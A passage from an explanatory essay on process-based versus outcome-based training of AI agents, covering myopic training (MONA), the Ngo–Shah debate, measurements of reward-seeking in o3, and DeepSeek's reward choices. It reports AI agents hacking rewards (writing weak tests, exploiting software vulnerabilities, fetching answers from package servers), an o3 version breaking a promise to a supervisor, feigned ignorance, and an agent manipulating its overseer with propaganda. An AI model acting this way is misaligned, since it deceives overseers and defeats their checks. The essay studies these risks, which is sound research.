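A simpler version of the mechanism does apply to language models, however. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concerns traits that training doesn't reward but that tend to accompany rewarded responses. If each response has a fixed amount of the trait, the average amount changes from one update to the next by

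T_(t+1) − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

Here, T is the average trait level, s is how much of the trait a response has, and ω_t is the factor by which the update multiplies the response's probability. The covariance is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely.

For example, suppose half of an agent's proposals come from thinking about the distant future, and auditors like these slightly better. An update makes these proposals 1.1 times as likely as before and the others 0.9 times as likely. The share from long-range thinking rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the covariance is 0.05. The auditors rewarded only good proposals, but this also made long-range thinking more common.

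In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards the same and varied how the trait was distributed over the responses. The trait changed differently in each case even though the average reward followed the same path, so a developer who watched only the average reward couldn't have told the cases apart. But a desire is harder to measure than a trait with a fixed score, so the equation shows how Byrnes's mechanism could work, but not how strong it would be.

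The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion in his report *Scheming AIs*. He thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode, even when the episodes are short. Foresight approval seems to be this kind of training, because it rewards each action for what it will probably achieve later.

Karnofsky accepts that a model might acquire such goals, but thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from training that rewards pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes grants that outcome supervision could make the problem worse. Even then, step supervision would still have to be combined with another method to deal with it.

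### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic and ordinary training differ less than they seem to. Suppose an overseer gives approval M(s, a) to action a in situation s. A developer could instead train an ordinary, far-sighted agent on the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′

Here, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. If an action has an approval of 0.8 and the best action after it has an approval of 0.9, then without discounting the first action's reward is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The agent can earn a total of 0.9 from the next situation onwards, so the first action's value is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, the same as its approval. The far-sighted agent therefore ranks actions exactly as the overseer does, and the best policy is the same under both kinds of training.

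Ngo concluded that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer's approval reflects an action's long-term consequences, an agent can do well by working out those consequences. Shah agreed.

Turner objected that the equivalence doesn't show that a policy is dangerous, because a developer can construct a reward that makes any policy the best one, even one chosen at random. In Turner's view, most reward functions favour an agent that seeks power, but most rules for scoring individual actions don't.

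Shah defended myopic training by arguing that it makes errors less harmful. A small mistake in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophic plan score highest, but a small mistake in approval is unlikely to do so, because the overseer would have to approve the actions that led to the catastrophe. His example was a simulated racing boat that learned to go in circles because this earned points. A person rating its moves wouldn't have approved of the circling.

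Ngo replied that a reward function can also penalize unwanted behaviour, if its designer is equally able to notice that behaviour. The weak-tests example gives a reason to side with Shah, because under ordinary training the evaluator had to notice the weak tests and penalize them enough to outweigh the later gain.

Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, receives approval for each paragraph separately, and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. An accurate prediction will include the propaganda, which may influence the overseer to rate the first paragraph more highly. Training would then strengthen the plan to manipulate, even though no credit passed between paragraphs.

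Ngo thinks a forecast vague enough to leave out the persuasive details would also be too vague to train a competent agent. If the task were to build a rocket, the overseer would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it needed. He expects engineering to depend on exact details even more than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough for the rocket would probably also be detailed enough to manipulate the overseer making the forecast.

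This does limit foresight approval, but the problem may be distant, because it arises only if the overseer can predict the agent's future work in great detail and can still be persuaded by it. In the much simpler loan experiment, ratings made in advance didn't bring back the hack, but approval based on a frozen model's actual decisions did.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out an exception. An agent that learns to imitate its overseer earns reward for matching what the overseer would do, so nobody has to judge the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo accepted this but doubted that imitation would compete with other methods. Shah hoped that AI assistance would keep the overseer ahead of the agent, so that the agent could reach superhuman performance without outdoing its overseer.

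Ngo also considered agents that tamper with the program that trains them. He thought an agent was very unlikely to discover by accident how to do this if developers took basic precautions. An agent that managed it would have been trying to, so its aims would already have been wrong. Myopic training would then have come too late to help, and the important question would be where those aims came from.

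### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues have tried to measure one such aim, reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect another goal.

The researchers studied several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained each version further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated a claim about what its grader wants as fact. Simply telling a model the claim isn't a reliable test, because the model may not believe it.

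They made two copies of each version. The first copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The other authority could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

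If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both shares and cancel out of the gap.

The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the average gap stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

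To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to exploit their rewards. One of them, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for another, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had a weaker tendency to hack.

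The trend in o3 may not be general. The pseudonymous vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not replicate, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, including their training, so it's hard to know why.

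How varied the training is may affect whether an agent comes to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more diverse training must be for it to take over.

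A simple calculation shows why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose a model at first succeeds at each type of task 10% of the time through a habit suited to that type, succeeds 0.01% of the time through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and otherwise fails. Success reinforces a habit only on its own type of task, but reinforces the general strategy on every type. With m types, reinforcement of the general strategy is proportional to m × 0.01%, compared with 10% for each habit, so the strategy grows faster than any single habit once there are more than 1,000 types. If the strategy were ten times rarer at first, this would take ten times as many types.

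We can't tell from either result whether step-level rewards make reward-seeking more or less likely. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run, not step scores with outcome scores, and van der Weij and colleagues made a prediction about the variety of environments. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with step scores and one with outcome scores, and comparing their grader gaps.

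Judging each step could either encourage or discourage reward-seeking. If one step judge scored every line of every task, learning what it scores highly would increase reward on every task, which should favour reward-seeking. But accurate step judgements might also teach good habits sooner. In the calculation above, raising the habits' success from 10% to 20% would double the number of task types needed for the general strategy to have the advantage.

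Which score the agent sought would also matter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are plausible, each with different risks. An agent that wanted a high score only for its present step would have no reason to prepare a later hack, but one that wanted a high total for the whole task would. Myopic training would discourage that preparation only if it lowered the agent's present score. In the programming task, writing trivial tests didn't lower that score, so an agent that already wanted a high total could have kept writing them.

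## What step judgements cost in capability

If an agent earns credit only for steps that its overseer would approve in advance, it won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The same restriction keeps it from learning elaborate schemes that the overseer would fail to recognize as harmful.

### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that the move, the 37th of the second game, was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say no human overseer could have predicted how much it would help. They think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn. Christiano accepted a similar limit for Arthur, who won't play a brilliant chess move if Hugh would dismiss it.

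In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move, because the rules determine who has won. When the evaluator is fallible, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery, or it may score well only because it is unlike anything the evaluator has judged before. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't be relied on to tell the difference, or even to notice the problem.

It is worth giving up both kinds of strategy if the hacks do more harm than the discoveries do good. Suppose a share q of the strange, high-scoring strategies are hacks that each cost L, and the rest are discoveries that each gain G. Blocking them all is worthwhile when

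q > G / (G + L)

If a hack does as much harm as a discovery does good, blocking these strategies is worthwhile only when more than half of them are hacks. The threshold falls to 1% if a hack does 99 times as much harm. In Go, none of these strategies are hacks, so blocking them would only make the AI lose more games.

This is roughly why Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They expect MONA to become more worthwhile as systems improve, especially once models can copy themselves, because developers may then miss some important hacks or be unable to undo them.

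An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. But some of the lost reward would have come from hacking, so the difference overstates the loss in capability. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

### Auditing a project from outside

A safer method's alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using it. Byrnes expects Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision to have a very high alignment tax, perhaps so high that a future AI trained this way couldn't do anything significant. He assumes that the AI chooses each proposal only by how it would look in an audit, so the project advances only as far as the auditors can recognize which proposals would help.

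Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to know that, an auditor would need to understand metallurgy, aerospace engineering and much of the design so far. Unlike the AI, the auditor hasn't been working on the design all along.

Byrnes says the auditor must be able not only to see that the email is reasonable, but also to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals, of which it may be the only one that helps. If she gives top marks to the useful email and, by mistake, to 1% of the useless ones, about ten useless emails tie with it among a thousand proposals, and about 10,000 among a million. An AI that chooses only by her marks then has no reason to prefer the useful one.

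A language model may do better than this, because it has learned from what engineers write and doesn't start with a million equally likely emails. Such habits probably also explain the varied tests that the MONA agent wrote in the programming experiment. But a developer would then be relying on habits that the step judgements don't protect.

Another of Byrnes's examples comes from the lidar project. The AI proposes spending $225 on an official laser safety standard because, it says, it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of pulse. It may be telling the truth, or it may already know the answer from other reading. Training rewards the proposal that scores best, which may not be an honest one.

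The auditor can ask herself whether she would be unsure, but her answer is a poor guide to what information the AI has. The AI has the history of the project, while she has more time for this step and a lifetime of other experience. The AI will therefore learn to request information that looks useful to her, which may not be the information it needs.

A developer could test the AI by asking it the question directly and rewarding a correct answer. Under myopic training, the AI would gain nothing by feigning ignorance to justify a later purchase. But whoever scores the test has to know the correct answer, which might mean buying the standard first.

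Byrnes also uses AlphaGo's Move 37 to argue that even an auditor with full knowledge of the project would reject a good proposal if its value depended on something about the world that only the AI understood. He feels more strongly about these losses of capability than about his doubts over safety, though he worries that he missed good answers by not looking hard enough.

### Better audits and longer steps

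One answer is to put more work into each audit. Karnofsky's procedure pauses for an audit at only a small share of steps. If an audit takes 100 times as much work as the step it covers, and one step in 1,000 gets an audit, auditing adds 10% to the work of the project. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a tournament between proposals, or even from an entire research project. AI assistants could also help an auditor with the metallurgy.

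Byrnes agrees thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss of capability, but doubts they would eliminate it. Judging the bolt email properly might require the auditor to redo much of the project. If each audit took as much work as 10,000 steps, auditing one step in 1,000 would take ten times as much work as the project.

The agent could also explain its reasons before the overseer approves a step. This would give the overseer some of the missing context, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that it can make hacking within a single step more likely, since a persuasive explanation may be false.

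Another answer is to lengthen the step wherever the evaluator is reliable. In Go, a developer could treat the whole game as one step, because the winner is clear, and an agent could then learn Move 37. A proof that a computer can check would also make a good single step, even if its intermediate lines look strange. This doesn't help with the aeroplane, since nobody can safely test the design by building it and carrying passengers. Step judgements are therefore likely to reduce capability most on tasks where the result is also hard to judge, which are the tasks where developers have most reason to want them.

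The loss in capability also depends on how good the overseer is. MONA lost almost none in the camera task when approval was accurate, but Heath's agent, which was trained briefly and overseen by learned classifiers, usually failed.

### Why mathematics showed no cost

OpenAI reported in 2023 that its step-level reward model chose correct solutions more often than its outcome model. OpenAI described this improvement as a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain".

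Both findings can be right, because the people judging the mathematics understood the steps. They knew the final answer and could check each line from the problem and the lines before it. They didn't have to know a project's history or guess what the model was unsure about. They could have verified even a clever line that surprised them.

The step model also only chose among finished solutions, so it could pass over an unusual solution but couldn't train the model that wrote them to stop producing unusual ones.

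OpenAI said it didn't know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Byrnes thought judging each step might not reduce capability, or might even increase it, for the AI of the time, which wasn't very good at working things out for itself. The disagreement is mainly about more capable systems doing work that their overseers can't easily follow.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step models

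OpenAI hoped that better performance would encourage developers to adopt process supervision. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it had given up on step-level reward models after trying them.

General reasoning doesn't divide into obvious steps, and it is hard to decide whether a given step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label them on the scale that training needs. DeepSeek also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model judges the steps. Retraining that model takes more computing power and complicates the training procedure. DeepSeek found such models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding searches, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It added that its own failure didn't prove the approach can't work.

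The objection about reward hacking also applies to learned models that judge outcomes. DeepSeek avoided these too for reasoning tasks, and used fixed rules instead. One rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's program on test cases. Another, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right format. R1-Zero, which was trained with these rules, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

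For general requests, where no rule can decide what is helpful, DeepSeek still used a learned reward model. It used the model only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's experience is therefore stronger evidence for using fixed rules instead of learned evaluators than for judging outcomes instead of steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* contains an argument much like the one about Move 37. DeepSeek suspected that teaching a model human patterns of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones. Without that teaching, R1-Zero learned to check its work, go back and try other approaches. A step judge might discourage these habits even though people can understand them. If a model tries a wrong approach and then corrects itself, a judge that marks every line as right or wrong will penalize the attempt, even if it was sensible to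 try.

R1-Zero was free to reason in any way, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable and slightly lowered performance. The reward scores the reasoning as a whole, not each step, but the result is a rare direct measurement of how much capability a model loses when its reasoning is judged.

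### Rewards for long tasks in 2026

Developers of open models publish the most detail about their rewards, and the rewards in their recent reports depend mostly on results. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it introduced no new algorithms for the stage of training that follows the model's initial training. It attributes essentially all of the improvement from this later stage to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. Each task has a problem, an environment to work in and a system for verifying the result. For programming tasks, several AI agents attempt the problem, and another inspects their work for errors in the task and for ways to cheat.

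Checkable results did not end reward hacking, which DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt during training. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and others got answers from servers that distribute software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each agent could access. Farquhar and colleagues recommended this approach for current systems, but it works only while developers notice the hacks.

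Developers increasingly use rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good result, to judge work that no program can check. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained judges its own work, and training improves its judging along with its other skills. This replaced an older kind of reward model that only outputs a number. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, though a model that judges itself might miss errors caused by its own blind spots. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) had already combined checkable rewards with rubric-based self-critique on open-ended tasks.

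A rubric usually scores the finished product on several criteria instead of judging each step of the work, though its many parts can make it look like step supervision. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, rewards a model for covering everything that a good answer should cover. An agent can meet such criteria without following a sound process.

Some developers deliberately leave the steps unjudged. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes an agent that produces documents and other files for office work. It first imitates filtered expert examples, then learns from a rubric score for the finished files. The researchers didn't penalize mistaken tool calls because they didn't want the agent to start preferring particular tools. The film-trailer agent's overuse of tools shows why this worry is reasonable.

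Researchers are nonetheless adding intermediate rewards more often, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), because a single result at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers score each turn for the accuracy of its tool calls and for how much useful information it gains. They restrict this training to fairly easy tasks that take few turns, because they found this more stable and more beneficial for a model of that size.

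*Agent World Model* (2026) uses a simpler step judgement. A program checks the format of each tool call, and a violation ends the run with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether the agent completed the task. Correct formatting adds no reward by itself, so the agent can't raise its reward by adding correctly formatted calls.

DeepSeek also uses a much finer signal than any of these. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it first trained specialist models, then trained a final model to imitate more than ten of them. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each word or piece of a word towards those of a specialist. But nobody judges whether each piece is good. The specialists learned partly from rewards like those described above, so if one learned to exploit its evaluator, the final model may copy the exploit piece by piece.

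### Did outcomes win?

In 2022, Ought predicted that developers would face strong pressure to optimize for outcomes. They might start with a system whose components each have a clear job, then adjust them all together to raise the overall score. The score would improve, but the components would no longer make sense on their own. Computer vision and language processing had already gone through this change, which Ought called "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning".

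Ought believed that a process-based system might also stay process-based as it changed. One component could propose changes to the system, and another could reject any that made the components' roles less distinct, even if they would improve results. But this would protect only the system that used it, and would work only if components with distinct roles could be told apart fairly clearly from those without them.

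The prediction about outcomes has held up well for training agents. Ought's own example was a literature review with separate steps for searching, screening and summarizing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* instead describes training a single model to research a question from start to finish. The model learns planning, searching and tool use together, without a hand-written workflow, and earns reward for correct solutions.

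Dividing a task into parts is still useful when a system is running. The model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) splits complex tasks into smaller problems and assigns them to several agents at once. During training, Moonshot keeps those agents fixed and trains only the model that directs them, because a single final result doesn't show which agent deserves the credit. The system therefore has the modular structure that Ought wanted without anyone needing to judge each part's work.

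Ought left open whether process-based or outcome-based training would win out, but suggested that impressive results from process-based feedback might change researchers' habits. OpenAI's results in mathematics were impressive, but they don't seem to have had that effect. Ought had expected developers to favor training on outcomes because it makes higher scores possible. That was one reason, but DeepSeek also chose final answers because a fixed rule could check them, whereas its step judges were learned models that it expected to be hacked. Equally dependable checks on steps would remove this second reason.

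Ought also believed that a little outcome-based optimization would probably be safe if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy. The agents in these reports are instead trained mostly by rewarding results, with a few step judgements added.

Ought's concern about tasks without outcome data still applies. Developers are focusing on problems with checkable answers, which helps little with thirty-year forecasts or public policy. Rubrics extend training to written reports on such subjects, but they can score only what is in the report. A rubric for the question about iron supplements could reward an agent for citing a randomized trial and discussing its risk of bias, but it wouldn't measure whether the person who followed the advice felt better.
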